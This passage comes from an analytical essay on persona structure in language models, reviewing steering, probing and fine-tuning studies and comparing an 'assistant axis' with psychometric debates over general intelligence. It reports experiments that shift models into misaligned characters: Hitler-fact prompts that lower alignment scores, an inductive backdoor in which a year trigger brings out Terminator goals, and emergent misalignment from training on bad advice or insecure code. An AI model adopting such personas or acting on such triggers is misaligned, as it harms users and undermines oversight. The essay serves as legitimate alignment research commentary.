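A second sign of a boundary is a sudden transition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist, then measured how likely it was to answer new yes-or-no questions as that persona would. With more examples, the probability rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Steering towards the persona produced the same S-shaped curve and reduced the number of examples needed.

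They describe the two sides of the steep part as distinct phases. But one smooth formula fits all of their results:

log-odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and the other four numbers come from fitting the curve. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the persona's probability to the probability of its absence. On data not used for fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

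A steep curve need not mean a boundary. Suppose the log-odds are −3 + 0.5 × N, where N is the number of examples. The probability is 5% with no examples, 27% with four, 50% with six, 73% with eight and 95% with twelve. It rises by 46 percentage points between four examples and eight, but by about 22 points between none and four, even though the log-odds rise by 2 in both cases. The steepness comes from converting log-odds to probabilities, and the same formula applies throughout. Bigelow and colleagues also considered only two options, the persona and everything else, so their analysis could not have revealed a third character in the middle.

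Berczi and colleagues found a similar curve without fine-tuning. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B with harmless facts about Hitler, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border". With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and its alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Even 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names caused no such shift. This suggests that the model has certain characters ready to adopt and doesn't build a new one from any set of examples. The result somewhat supports discreteness, although a smooth space could also contain well-learned characters with little between them. In a reply to a comment, the researchers say that personas brought on by prompts alone are largely role-play.

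Another of their experiments is close to the missing test of history against the latest message, but in reverse, because it kept the history the same and changed the latest message. They mixed the Hitler facts with ordinary AI answers in one prompt and put a marker around only the facts. When the next question had the marker, the model answered as Hitler almost every time, and when it didn't, the model stayed closer to the Assistant. The form of the last message was therefore enough to determine the character. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes an equally abrupt switch in a fine-tuned model, which adopts the goals of the murderous Terminator when told that the year is 1984. Such switches show that characters can be sharply distinct, but also that a model can easily be moved out of some of them.

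The average curves from Lu and colleagues can't show whether drift is sudden or gradual. If 100 conversations each jumped from 6 to 1 on the axis, ten at each of ten turns, the average would fall smoothly by 0.5 per turn even though none of the conversations changed gradually. The individual conversations they show include slow declines, so at least some of the movement is gradual. Plotting every conversation separately would show how common jumps are.

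The third and most informative sign is hysteresis, a difference between the thresholds for entering and leaving. If each fact that fits the character adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the formula above and each contrary fact subtracts 0.5, the model is evenly balanced at a surplus of six fitting facts, whether the surplus is rising or falling. If the character were a basin, the model might enter it at a surplus of six but leave only when the surplus had dropped to two. Between two and six, the model's character would depend on whether the surplus had come from above or below that range, which no formula that only adds up the evidence could reproduce.

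None of these studies has measured both thresholds for one character in one unchanged model. Berczi and colleagues showed that contrary facts slow the move into the Hitler character and partly reverse the fine-tuned version. But they didn't take a model into the character with facts alone and then bring it out again.

The model's own replies would complicate such an experiment. Once the model starts answering as the character, each reply adds evidence for that character, so it would take more contrary facts to make the model leave it, even if the model only added up evidence. Researchers could prevent this by writing the replies themselves and keeping them the same in both directions. But the text may not be the only thing that maintains a character, since Beckmann and Butlin changed how a model identified itself by editing its stored activations without changing the transcript.

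### Regions and the counting of minds

Beckmann and Butlin want to find regions because they are asking which parts of a language model, if any, we should count as minds. The usual candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. They add two candidates based on personas but don't claim to settle which of the three is right.

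On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona region is active, so a conversation that drifts from the Assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces its behaviour when a given region is active, so every appearance of Aura across the model's conversations belongs to one mind. Suppose a user becomes attached to Aura, loses the account and coaxes the same model back into that character. It seems natural to say the user has found Aura again, and the model-persona view explains why.

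That view needs discrete regions because it has to say when characters in separate conversations are the same one. Suppose a series of conversations settle at points 0.1 apart along the axis, from Aura at 1.0 to the Assistant at 6. Each character is so similar to the next that it would be arbitrary to call them different. But if each is the same mind as the next, then the first must be the same as the last, and Aura is the Assistant. A gap between Aura and the Assistant that the model rarely occupies would break this chain.

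The instance-persona view compares stretches of a single conversation, so it needs only a way to decide which changes are large enough to end one mind and begin another. Beckmann and Butlin say that discrete regions would provide this but may not be necessary. For example, a reversal of the model's values might count as such a change even if nobody could identify the exact turn at which it happened.

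Both views have other problems. A new persona can draw on everything the model has stored from the conversation so far, so on the instance-persona view a new mind starts out connected to its predecessor's thoughts. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after a brain injury but who is usually regarded as the same person. They also found that while Qwen processes the user's messages, its position on the assistant axis seems to reflect the user rather than its own persona. A persona-mind would then exist only intermittently, unless being ready to resume counts as existing. On the model-persona view, a mind would have no memory linking its conversations and could believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another.

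If the model-persona view is right, different models may contain different numbers of minds. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that prompting the Chinese model GLM as Claude brings out a second character with Claude's style and less censorship, while the same kind of prompt doesn't change Kimi's style or behaviour. This difference suggests that the number of regions could be a fact about each network and not just about how researchers divide up the space. The comparison doesn't count the regions, though, because a character that a prompt can select isn't necessarily a basin.

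Beckmann and Butlin also consider the objection that personas are personalities, not individuals. People can change personality and remain themselves, and two people can have much the same personality. A defender of the virtual instance view could therefore accept that a network has dedicated mechanisms for the Assistant and for Aura, and say that these give each instance its temperament. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this position is coherent but that we don't have to accept it, and that an advantage of their views is that they locate minds where there are mind-like sets of values and traits.

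The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because no discovery about regions could answer it. Even if persona space had sharp gaps and clear hysteresis, the regions could still be a few personalities that many separate individuals share. The model-persona view needs discrete regions, but finding them wouldn't establish it. Whether a character is a definite structure inside the network is a separate question, since a personality with real boundaries would be as definite as a mind with them.

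## What else in the model changes with the character

Even if a personality has real boundaries, it might change only what the model writes. A model answering as Charles Darwin could keep the preferences and factual knowledge it uses as the Assistant. Or the change might also reach the representations behind its choices and judgements of fact, which would fit better with the gateway hypothesis that one direction gives access to a broad set of behaviours. Three studies from 2026 tested how far the change goes.

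### Preferences that follow the character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. They gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, fiction and harmful requests, and had it choose which task in each pair to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more consistently the model picks that task over others. They then trained a probe, a linear formula that predicts a task's utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. They didn't assign the model a role at this stage, so the probe learned only from the default Assistant's choices. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87.

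The researchers then prompted the model to play six other characters and applied the same probe. One was Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. His utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have had about the same correlation with his utilities. The actual correlation was positive, at 0.24, though that accounts for only 6% of the variation. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would predict.

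When the probes were tested on a character they hadn't been trained on, their errors leaned towards the preferences of the training character. After the researchers controlled for the preferences of the character being tested, the predictions still had a correlation of 0.67 with the training character's preferences, compared with 0.29 with the Assistant's. If a single hidden agent were playing all these characters, the errors might have leaned towards one common set of preferences instead.

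A more direct test paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions and followed each request with a reply that carried it out. At the end of the reply, the probe scored the harmful version 4.52 points lower than the harmless one under the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher under Kross. To check whether the conversation's wording could explain this reversal, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of a passage without taking on a character. That probe's gap shrank from −3.23 under the Assistant to −1.01 under Kross but stayed negative, so the wording probably explains part of the shift but not the reversal. However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both points in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap moved towards zero without crossing it.

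Steering Gemma with the preference direction controlled its choices almost completely. The method adds the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracts it from those of the other. Averaged over the six characters, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% to 95% depending on the steering, which could even make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one. The direction may simply mark a task as the one to do, whoever is choosing. In that case, the result shows that the characters share a mechanism for choosing, but not that they share a way of valuing things. Open-ended replies suggest that the direction does more than mark a task, since weak steering raised the evilness of Kross's replies from 3.14 to 4.9 on a judge's scale, while the Assistant's stayed at the bottom of the scale at every strength.

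The evidence is mixed for characters trained into the weights. A probe from ordinary Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned versions better than their similarity to the original would suggest. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, probes failed to transfer, with correlations of −0.10 from Assistant to sadist and 0.05 in the other direction. Their seven-character comparison used only Gemma, so either the training or the larger model could explain the failure.

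### Truth over the course of a conversation

We would expect different characters to like different tasks. It is less obvious that they would differ on facts, which are the same whoever is speaking. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They supplied each answer in turn as the model's reply and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No".

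The measure is the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's, summed over the questions. If the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "No" scores 3 while "Yes" scores −2, the margin for that question is 5. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the incorrect answer is now closer to the "true" end than the correct one.

A direction found this way might track what the model is supposed to say rather than what is true. When the researchers told the model it was opposite day and showed it two inverted answers, the margins reversed even for basic science. They refitted the direction with opposite-day examples so that it distinguished the correct answer in both settings.

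They then replayed two conversations to the model, one about whether a chatbot is conscious and one in which a chatbot teaches the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margins reversed for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's own answers changed too. It got 77.8% of the chakra questions right without the conversation and none right after it, but its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

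The reversal seems to depend on the part the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margins swung as the speaker changed sides. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and has not fundamentally changed its knowledge. The speed of the swings fits that conclusion, but they tested few conversations. They also recorded the activations after the answer, so they can't show that this direction affected what the model said.

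A separate steering experiment used a direction taken from just before the answer. Without a prior conversation, steering along this direction made the model answer "yes" more often, but after the chakra conversation it made the model answer "yes" less often. The effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation. The effects of steering along other fixed directions, including the assistant axis, could also reverse.

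### Playing Darwin

Prompting changed much less in a study of historical characters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten real people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scored the statements with a probe trained on ordinary facts.

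When a system prompt told the model to play a character such as Darwin, it identified itself as that character every time. The prompt lowered the truth scores of all kinds of statement, but the drop was smallest for falsehoods the character would believe. Those falsehoods still scored close to the ones the character would reject, so the model spoke as Darwin without representing Darwin's errors as true.

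The researchers also compared three kinds of training, using a scale where the average falsehood scores 0 and the average truth scores 1. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. The second was Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on self-descriptions. The third was fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment. To test commitment, they presented a false claim as the model's own earlier statement, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

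| Training | Rise on the truth scale | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. With 7,049 examples each, a model trained to be Ada Lovelace rose by 0.17 and a misaligned one by 0.44, so the amount of training doesn't explain the gap.

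The contrast is real but smaller than the table suggests. The 0.28 figure covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, the two categories out of 13 with the largest rises. The average across all 13 is about 0.11, and the figure for simple factual errors hardly changed. The misaligned models also defended those simple errors at high rates, so their tendency to defend false claims isn't specific to evil ones.

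The angle of the truth direction doesn't distinguish emergent misalignment from other character training either. At layer 56, Sturgeon and colleagues report a cosine between the directions before and after training of 0.82 for ordinary character fine-tuning, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training, so the intermediate method, Open Character Training, turned the direction furthest. They contrast the 0.58 with 0.97 for ordinary fine-tuning, but the 0.97 comes from a different layer.

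Training on bad medical advice also gives a model practice in stating falsehoods, which could disturb its representation of truth without any change of character. Insecure code contains no such statements, yet training Qwen2.5-14B on it raised the scores for atrocity denial by 0.23, compared with 0.41 for medical advice. This happened even though only 1.3% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on the code. Practice in stating falsehoods is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

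### Shallow roles and deeper characters

Beckmann and Butlin use the historical results to separate shallow roles from the deeper personas beneath them. On their account, the model can play Darwin but has no Darwin persona. In another of their examples, the Assistant still refuses harmful requests when it plays Voldemort, but a model with a deeply induced Voldemort character does not.

The Open Character Training results suggest that depth is a matter of degree. The same 15 characters had little effect on truth representations after ordinary fine-tuning and a larger effect after the longer procedure. Depth therefore depends on how researchers induce a character as well as on which character it is, so a role that is shallow in one experiment may not be in another.

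A conversation about chakras reversed truth scores without any training, while a prompt to be Darwin barely moved them. The most likely reason is that the model had apparently spent several turns of the chakra conversation making claims on the topic of the test questions, whereas the Darwin prompt didn't include anything about the aether. The reversal may therefore reflect consistency with earlier statements more than a new outlook. The models and probes also differed, so a direct test would be better. Researchers could have a model defend the aether as Darwin for ten turns, then score claims about both the aether and other Victorian errors that never came up. If the other errors also moved towards "true", the character would be a better explanation than consistency alone.

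### How a character carries over between replies

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on what makes a character persist during a conversation. Both used one model, Qwen3-32B, and one conversation from Lu and colleagues, in which the model comes to speak as a conscious entity called Aura.

Activation capping pushes the model back when it strays too far from the Assistant. In one experiment, the researchers applied it only while the model wrote its replies. This kept the model's position on the assistant axis near the Assistant during those replies, but barely changed its position while it processed the user's messages. The researchers therefore think the axis reflects the user while the model processes those messages.

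Other parts of the activations may still reflect the character. Gilg and colleagues measured activations at the end of the user's message and found traces of the current character's preferences. Their prompt describing the character was part of the same message, so the two situations aren't quite alike. Even so, a character could affect how a model processes a request without changing the model's position on this axis.

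In the other experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited the model's stored activations, the numbers it keeps for each token it has processed and that its attention heads use when it writes later tokens. They shifted these numbers along the assistant axis by about 15% in layers 32 to 47, only for tokens in the model's earlier replies, and left the transcript unchanged. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". On 12 other questions, about experience, morality and safety, the edit lowered the average resemblance to Aura from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

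The model therefore doesn't work out its character afresh from the words of the transcript. But ten answers to one question in one conversation are much weaker evidence than answers from ten conversations would be. The paper doesn't describe the control that the causal test requires, an edit of the same size in a random direction, although it refers readers to a code repository for further baselines. The edit also moved the model towards its default, which is probably the easiest direction to move it. Turning an ordinary Assistant conversation into Aura by the same method would be more convincing.

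### One change or many

Of these studies, the edit of stored activations gives the strongest causal evidence, because it changed how the model described itself without changing the text. The studies of preferences and truth changed the character through prompts, conversations or training, which also change many other things. They show that these representations vary with the character, but not that the model's position in persona space causes the variation. Researchers could test this by steering a model along the assistant axis or an evil vector while keeping the prompt fixed, then reading the preference and truth probes.

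A shared preference direction could explain why a character's traits occur together. If many decisions depend on the same representation of what is worth doing, changing that representation would alter them all at once. Beckmann and Butlin similarly suggest that personas largely share the same circuits, and that persona vectors adjust how these circuits operate. But when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choices 98% to 99% of the time, so its decisions don't all depend on that direction. Removing random directions changed more of its choices, which is puzzling because a random direction in a 5,376-dimensional space should carry very little information.

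Emergent misalignment is also less unified than the idea of one evil character implies. In the model trained on insecure code, claims denying atrocities moved towards "true", but claims that AI should dominate humans moved 0.36 towards "false".

Neither the assistant axis nor a list of separate trait levels explains why one change of character reverses preferences over hundreds of requests. The region picture explains this better, because in it a character comes with a broad and coherent set of behaviours. But a smooth persona space without boundaries would predict the same thing, and the intermediate results for Open Character Training fit a continuum at least as well as a set of separate regions.

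## The dispute over general intelligence and the meaning of a first component

Traits that change together may share one cause, depend on many overlapping causes or influence each other. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over which of these explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some explain it by a single general ability, called g, while others regard g as only a summary of the scores. The claim that the assistant axis is the structure behind the Assistant's traits faces much the same objections, although researchers can do experiments on a language model that they can't do on a person.

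### Spearman's table

The English psychologist Charles Spearman published the first evidence for g in 1904. At a preparatory school for boys, Spearman compared examination ranks in four subjects with musical ability and with pitch discrimination, meaning how small a difference between two tones a boy could hear. These are the correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
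| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, though the sample was tiny. The pitch figures come from only 22 boys, all of whom took music lessons.

The table also has a finer pattern, which Spearman called a hierarchy. The correlations mostly shrink from left to right and from top to bottom, as they would if there were a single cause. Suppose each measure depends on g to some degree, called its loading, and shares nothing else with the other measures. Then

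correlation of two measures = loading of the first × loading of the second

If four measures have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor, the first two correlate with the third at 0.63 and 0.56, and with the fourth at 0.54 and 0.48. In both cases, the ratio of the first correlation to the second is 1.125. The ratio is also nearly constant in Spearman's table, where the correlations of Classics with the last four measures are 1.02 to 1.16 times those of French.

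Spearman concluded that dissimilar tasks correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one cause, and he declined to discuss what the function might be. According to the essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), his strict theory did not last because larger and more varied sets of tests still showed correlations after researchers had accounted for the general factor. Psychologists then kept g as the largest of several factors.

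### How large a first component to expect

Positive correlations are enough to produce a large first component. Suppose k measures each have a variance of 1 and every pair has the same correlation, r. The total variance is k. The first component gives every measure the same weight, 1/√k, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r. Its share of the total is therefore

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For ten measures that all correlate at 0.3, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 2.7)/10, or 37%, and each of the other nine components has 7%. For 100 measures with the same correlation, the first component has 31% and each of the others has 0.7%. The ratio of the first component to the next rises from about five to 44, although the correlation between measures is the same. Spearman's six measures have an average correlation of 0.61, so the formula gives their first component 68%.

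When all the measures correlate positively, every measure also loads positively on the first component. The component's weights are chosen to maximize its variance, which is a sum of terms that each multiply two weights by the correlation between their measures. If some weights are negative and others positive, making them all positive without changing their size raises some terms and lowers none, so the best weights all have the same sign. *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) derives this from the Frobenius–Perron theorem, a result about tables of non-negative numbers. Finding that every test loads positively on g therefore adds nothing to finding that the tests correlate positively.

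*g, a Statistical Myth* illustrates the point with 1,000 sets of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average, or 29% when the correlations were all below 0.5. According to the essay, g typically describes around a third of the variance on actual intelligence tests. These figures come from factor analysis, which separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. In the example of ten measures, factor analysis would give the general factor 30% rather than 37%.

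This shows that the size of the first component is poor evidence about why mental tests correlate positively, though it doesn't explain why they do. The same applies to the Big Five vectors, whose average cosine was 0.39 after neuroticism was reversed. For five measures, the formula gives 51%, close to the 52% calculated from the full table, so the percentage adds little to what the average cosine already shows.

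Here the comparison favours the assistant axis, because the algebra that guarantees a general factor for test scores doesn't guarantee one for roles. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector before their analysis, so the remaining vectors add up to zero. The dot products of any one of them with the whole set, itself included, must therefore also add up to zero. Each vector's product with itself is positive, so at least one of its products with the others must be negative. This means the roles can't all resemble one another in the way that all mental tests correlate.

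### Thurstone and the choice of axes

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone accepted that mental tests have something in common but denied that their correlations uniquely identify g. *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934) treated each test as a point in a space of factors. The correlations fix the points' positions relative to one another, but the researcher can still rotate the axes.

Suppose a verbal test loads 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0.2 on a spatial one, while a puzzle loads 0.2 and 0.8. To get the correlation between the tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results, which gives 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, both tests load 0.71 on the first factor, while on the second the verbal test loads 0.42 and the puzzle −0.42. The correlation is still 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. One researcher could therefore report two abilities and another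 could report general intelligence plus a contrast between words and shapes, and no further testing of this kind could show which of them was right.

Thurstone trusted clusters more than axes, because rotating the axes does not move the clusters. In nine tests given by W. P. Alexander, he found a cluster of verbal tests and a cluster of performance tests such as mazes. In another set of 20 tests, the clusters were verbal and perceptual. William Brown had taken the perceptual cluster to represent g and attributed what was left to verbal ability. Thurstone answered that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat perception as the special ability. He thought the fundamental abilities probably lay at the edges of the region occupied by the tests. He called an axis through the middle "fictitious", though useful for rough description.

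Defenders of g reasonably reply that Thurstone's clusters are positively correlated, as he acknowledged, so a researcher can factor the clusters and find a general factor at the next level up. The psychologist John Carroll was a prominent advocate of this hierarchical method, which shows that turning the axes doesn't remove the common variation. But the reply has the weakness described above, since positive correlations among clusters guarantee a general factor just as positive correlations among tests do.

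Outside knowledge can also be a reason to prefer one set of axes. *Factor Models in Statistics* gives the example of data in which most cases differ from the average along only one or a few axes. Those axes describe the data most simply, although other axes would not be wrong.

The contrast vector sets the direction of the assistant axis using an outside criterion, the default Assistant's average activation. This is a better reason for choosing a direction than the amount of variance along it, but it makes the axis partly a matter of definition.

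The contrast vector points to a somewhat different character in different models. Lu and colleagues compared the default activation with their trait vectors and found that Gemma's Assistant was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic, patient and diplomatic. Thurstone raised a similar objection to g, that its exact definition changed from one set of tests to another. Here the character varies even though the vector is computed the same way in each model, so "the Assistant" may describe a position relative to other roles more than a fixed set of traits.

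His preference for clusters suggests another analysis. Researchers could look for groups of role vectors that stay close together however the axes are turned, or for a set of directions where most characters differ from the average along only one. If such directions existed and matched traits like humour or cruelty, that would favour separate trait vectors over a single axis.

### Gould and the charge of reification

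In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reifying g by treating the first component of test scores, a mathematical summary, as a thing in the head that people have in different amounts. Borsboom's *Latent variables* (2009) opens with a related warning from the psychologist B. F. Skinner that anyone who forms the noun "ability" from the adjective "able" is "in trouble".

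*g, a Statistical Myth* analyses ten attributes of car models and finds that two factors describe 83% of the variance. The first is essentially size, with positive loadings for length, weight, price and horsepower and a negative one for fuel economy. It is a sensible summary of these attributes, but it does not correspond to any part of a car that causes them. The two factors also fail a test of whether they explain the correlations, because horsepower and fuel economy remain related after controlling for both factors.

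Borsboom (2006) gives a more technical version of the objection. A principal component is a weighted sum of measurements. The measurements determine the component, just as the answers on a test determine the total mark, so the component can't cause the measurements. If a personality trait causes people to answer a questionnaire in a certain way, it can't be the principal component of their answers.

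Carroll (1995), in *Reflections on Stephen Jay Gould's The mismeasure of man (1981)*, replied that Gould had misunderstood the purpose of factor analysis. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist whom Gould criticised, pointed out that scientists regularly use observable effects to infer things they can't observe. That is a fair answer to the charge that inferring g is a fallacy in itself. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden went further in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), arguing that models with unobserved variables make consistent sense only if those variables are real. On their view, a researcher who uses such a model to explain scores is making a claim about what exists and has to defend it.

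Defenders of g also cite the stability and predictive value of intelligence scores. An article in The Psychologist reports that about half of the variance in measured intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80, and that differences in intelligence are important predictors of life outcomes. These findings make it hard to dismiss the scores as meaningless, but they don't show that g is a single thing, because a sum of many stable and predictive abilities would also be stable and predictive.

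The assistant axis has an advantage over g here because researchers can steer a model along it, whereas they can't raise a child's g and leave everything else unchanged. But steering along a composite changes its parts even if they have no common cause. Suppose a network stores how calm it is in one number and how methodical it is in another, with no connection between them. Adding 2 to both numbers would make the network calmer and more methodical, and a judge would find it more like the Assistant, even though nothing in the network represents the two traits together.

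A better experiment would compare pushes that move the model equally far along the axis. In this example, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) have the same projection on (1, 1). If later layers used only the model's position along that direction, all three pushes would have the same effect. If the traits were separate, (4, 0) would make the model calmer but no more methodical. Steering along the axis alone can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers could run the comparison with real trait vectors by scaling each one to move the model equally far along the assistant axis, then scoring every Assistant trait.

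### Thomson's dice

Tests can correlate positively without all sharing a cause. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed this by imitating ten mental tests with 145 dice, each representing one small, independent cause. 109 dice counted towards one test each, and the other 36 each counted towards several tests, but never more than five. He threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and added up each boy's score on each test.

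Two tests correlate in this model because some of the same dice count towards both:

correlation = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which should be 1 for a perfect hierarchy. The average was 1.04, and on a stricter version it was 1.01. Spearman's method would therefore have indicated a general factor, although the dice had none.

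Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately, and Spearman's published reply compared this to prearranging cards and coins. In later versions, Thomson left the overlaps to chance. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small independent causes, called bonds, and each test draws on 400 of them at random. Any two tests will then share about 160 bonds, so they will correlate at about 160/400 = 0.4. The first component of ten such tests accounts for about 46% of the variance, even though a bond would contribute to all ten only by chance.

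The hierarchy also appears, because if one test draws on a proportion p of the bonds and another on q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. Spearman expected the same form from a single cause, with √p and √q as the loadings. For example, a test that uses 40% of the bonds and one that uses 10% have an expected correlation of 0.2.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson only divided general ability into parts and didn't get rid of it, because if any bond can help with any test, each bond is a piece of general ability. Tredoux adds that chance alone doesn't produce the pattern, because the model has to assume that each test draws on a fixed proportion of the bonds. He also asks how a mind would divide a problem among hundreds of bonds and combine their results. He reports that Jensen considered the theory too vague to test directly, and that Hans Eysenck thought it unlikely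 given the evidence from reaction times.

Tredoux is right that the bonds have a general sum. In the example with 1,000 bonds, a person's total over all of them correlates with each test at √0.4, or 0.63, so the total behaves just like g in the statistics. But strengthening one bond would improve only the tests that use it, about 40% of them, whereas strengthening a single general cause would improve every test. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of the two models, describes Thomson's bonds and Spearman's g as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of the brain.

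In 1916, Thomson wrote that the mathematics left entirely open whether general ability was real. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) began a revival of his model. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a way scores might still distinguish the bonds model from factor models. If a few factors produce the scores on many tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors. If there are more bonds than tests, expected scores don't seem to have this restriction.

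This is probably the most serious challenge to the assistant axis. A large network has thousands of features, and Assistant-like traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" could each draw on a different but overlapping set of them. The traits would then vary together across roles, and their first component would look like a single quantity. Lu and colleagues' interpretation is compatible with this, since they conclude that the Assistant comes from a mix of many character archetypes and tropes.

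Unlike Thomson, interpretability researchers can look for the bonds. They could use a sparse autoencoder to divide the axis into features, then turn down each one in a model acting as the Assistant. If Thomson's account applies, turning down each feature would weaken a different subset of the traits, whereas if the traits have a single cause, turning down one feature or a small group would weaken nearly all of them. The misalignment features that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o included the broad toxic persona feature and several narrower ones, so a model may well contain both a fairly general cause and many specific ones.

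### Abilities that help one another grow

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities correlate because they strengthen one another during development. A child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. The paper calls this mutualism and shows that it can make all abilities correlate positively without a common cause.

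In a simplified version with two abilities, each has its own limit and gains a fraction of the other's level:

vocabulary = vocabulary limit + 0.2 × reading
reading = reading limit + 0.2 × vocabulary

A child whose vocabulary and reading limits are both 10 ends up at 12.5 in both abilities. A second child has a vocabulary limit of 16 and a reading limit of 10. Solving the two equations gives 18.75 for vocabulary and 13.75 for reading. The second child reads better than the first even though their reading limits are the same. If the two limits are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities will correlate at 0.38.

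Correlations at one age can't establish either mutualism or g. Bartholomew and colleagues' revival of the bonds model also explains them without a general cause, so choosing between the explanations requires evidence about how abilities change. Thurstone proposed a suitable experiment in 1934, in which psychologists would train one ability, measure how far the improvement transferred to others, and compare that transfer with the known correlations. Mutualism predicts that the transfer will follow the links between abilities.

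Traits in a language model could reinforce each other in two ways. During post-training, learning to be calm might make it easier to learn to be methodical. While the model writes, a calm opening sentence might make a methodical second sentence more likely, because each new word depends on the words before it. The role vectors average over whole replies, so the second process could contribute to the first component. Researchers could check this by measuring the traits just before the first word of a reply, before the model has written anything that could influence them.

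Hunter and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments come close to what Thurstone proposed. The results don't favour a simple form of mutualism, because the side effects matched the general drift from training more closely than they matched the way traits go together in people. However, the models had already developed before fine-tuning, and van der Maas and colleagues' theory is about growth. A closer test would be to train many copies of a model from an early snapshot, giving each copy extra practice in one Assistant trait.

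Some side effects of steering look more like links between traits than like one shared cause, because thoroughness and admitting uncertainty had opposite effects on each other. A single quantity that raised both traits could not produce this by itself, but a network of influences could, since one trait can strengthen another that weakens it in return.

### Differences between people and causes within one person

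Even a correct account of how people differ may not describe what happens inside any one of them. Suppose three typists manage 40, 60 and 80 words a minute and make six, four and two errors. The faster typists make fewer errors, but if the slowest speeds up from 40 words a minute to 50, their errors may rise from six to eight. A single dimension of typing skill describes the differences between the three typists well, but it wrongly implies that each would make fewer errors by hurrying.

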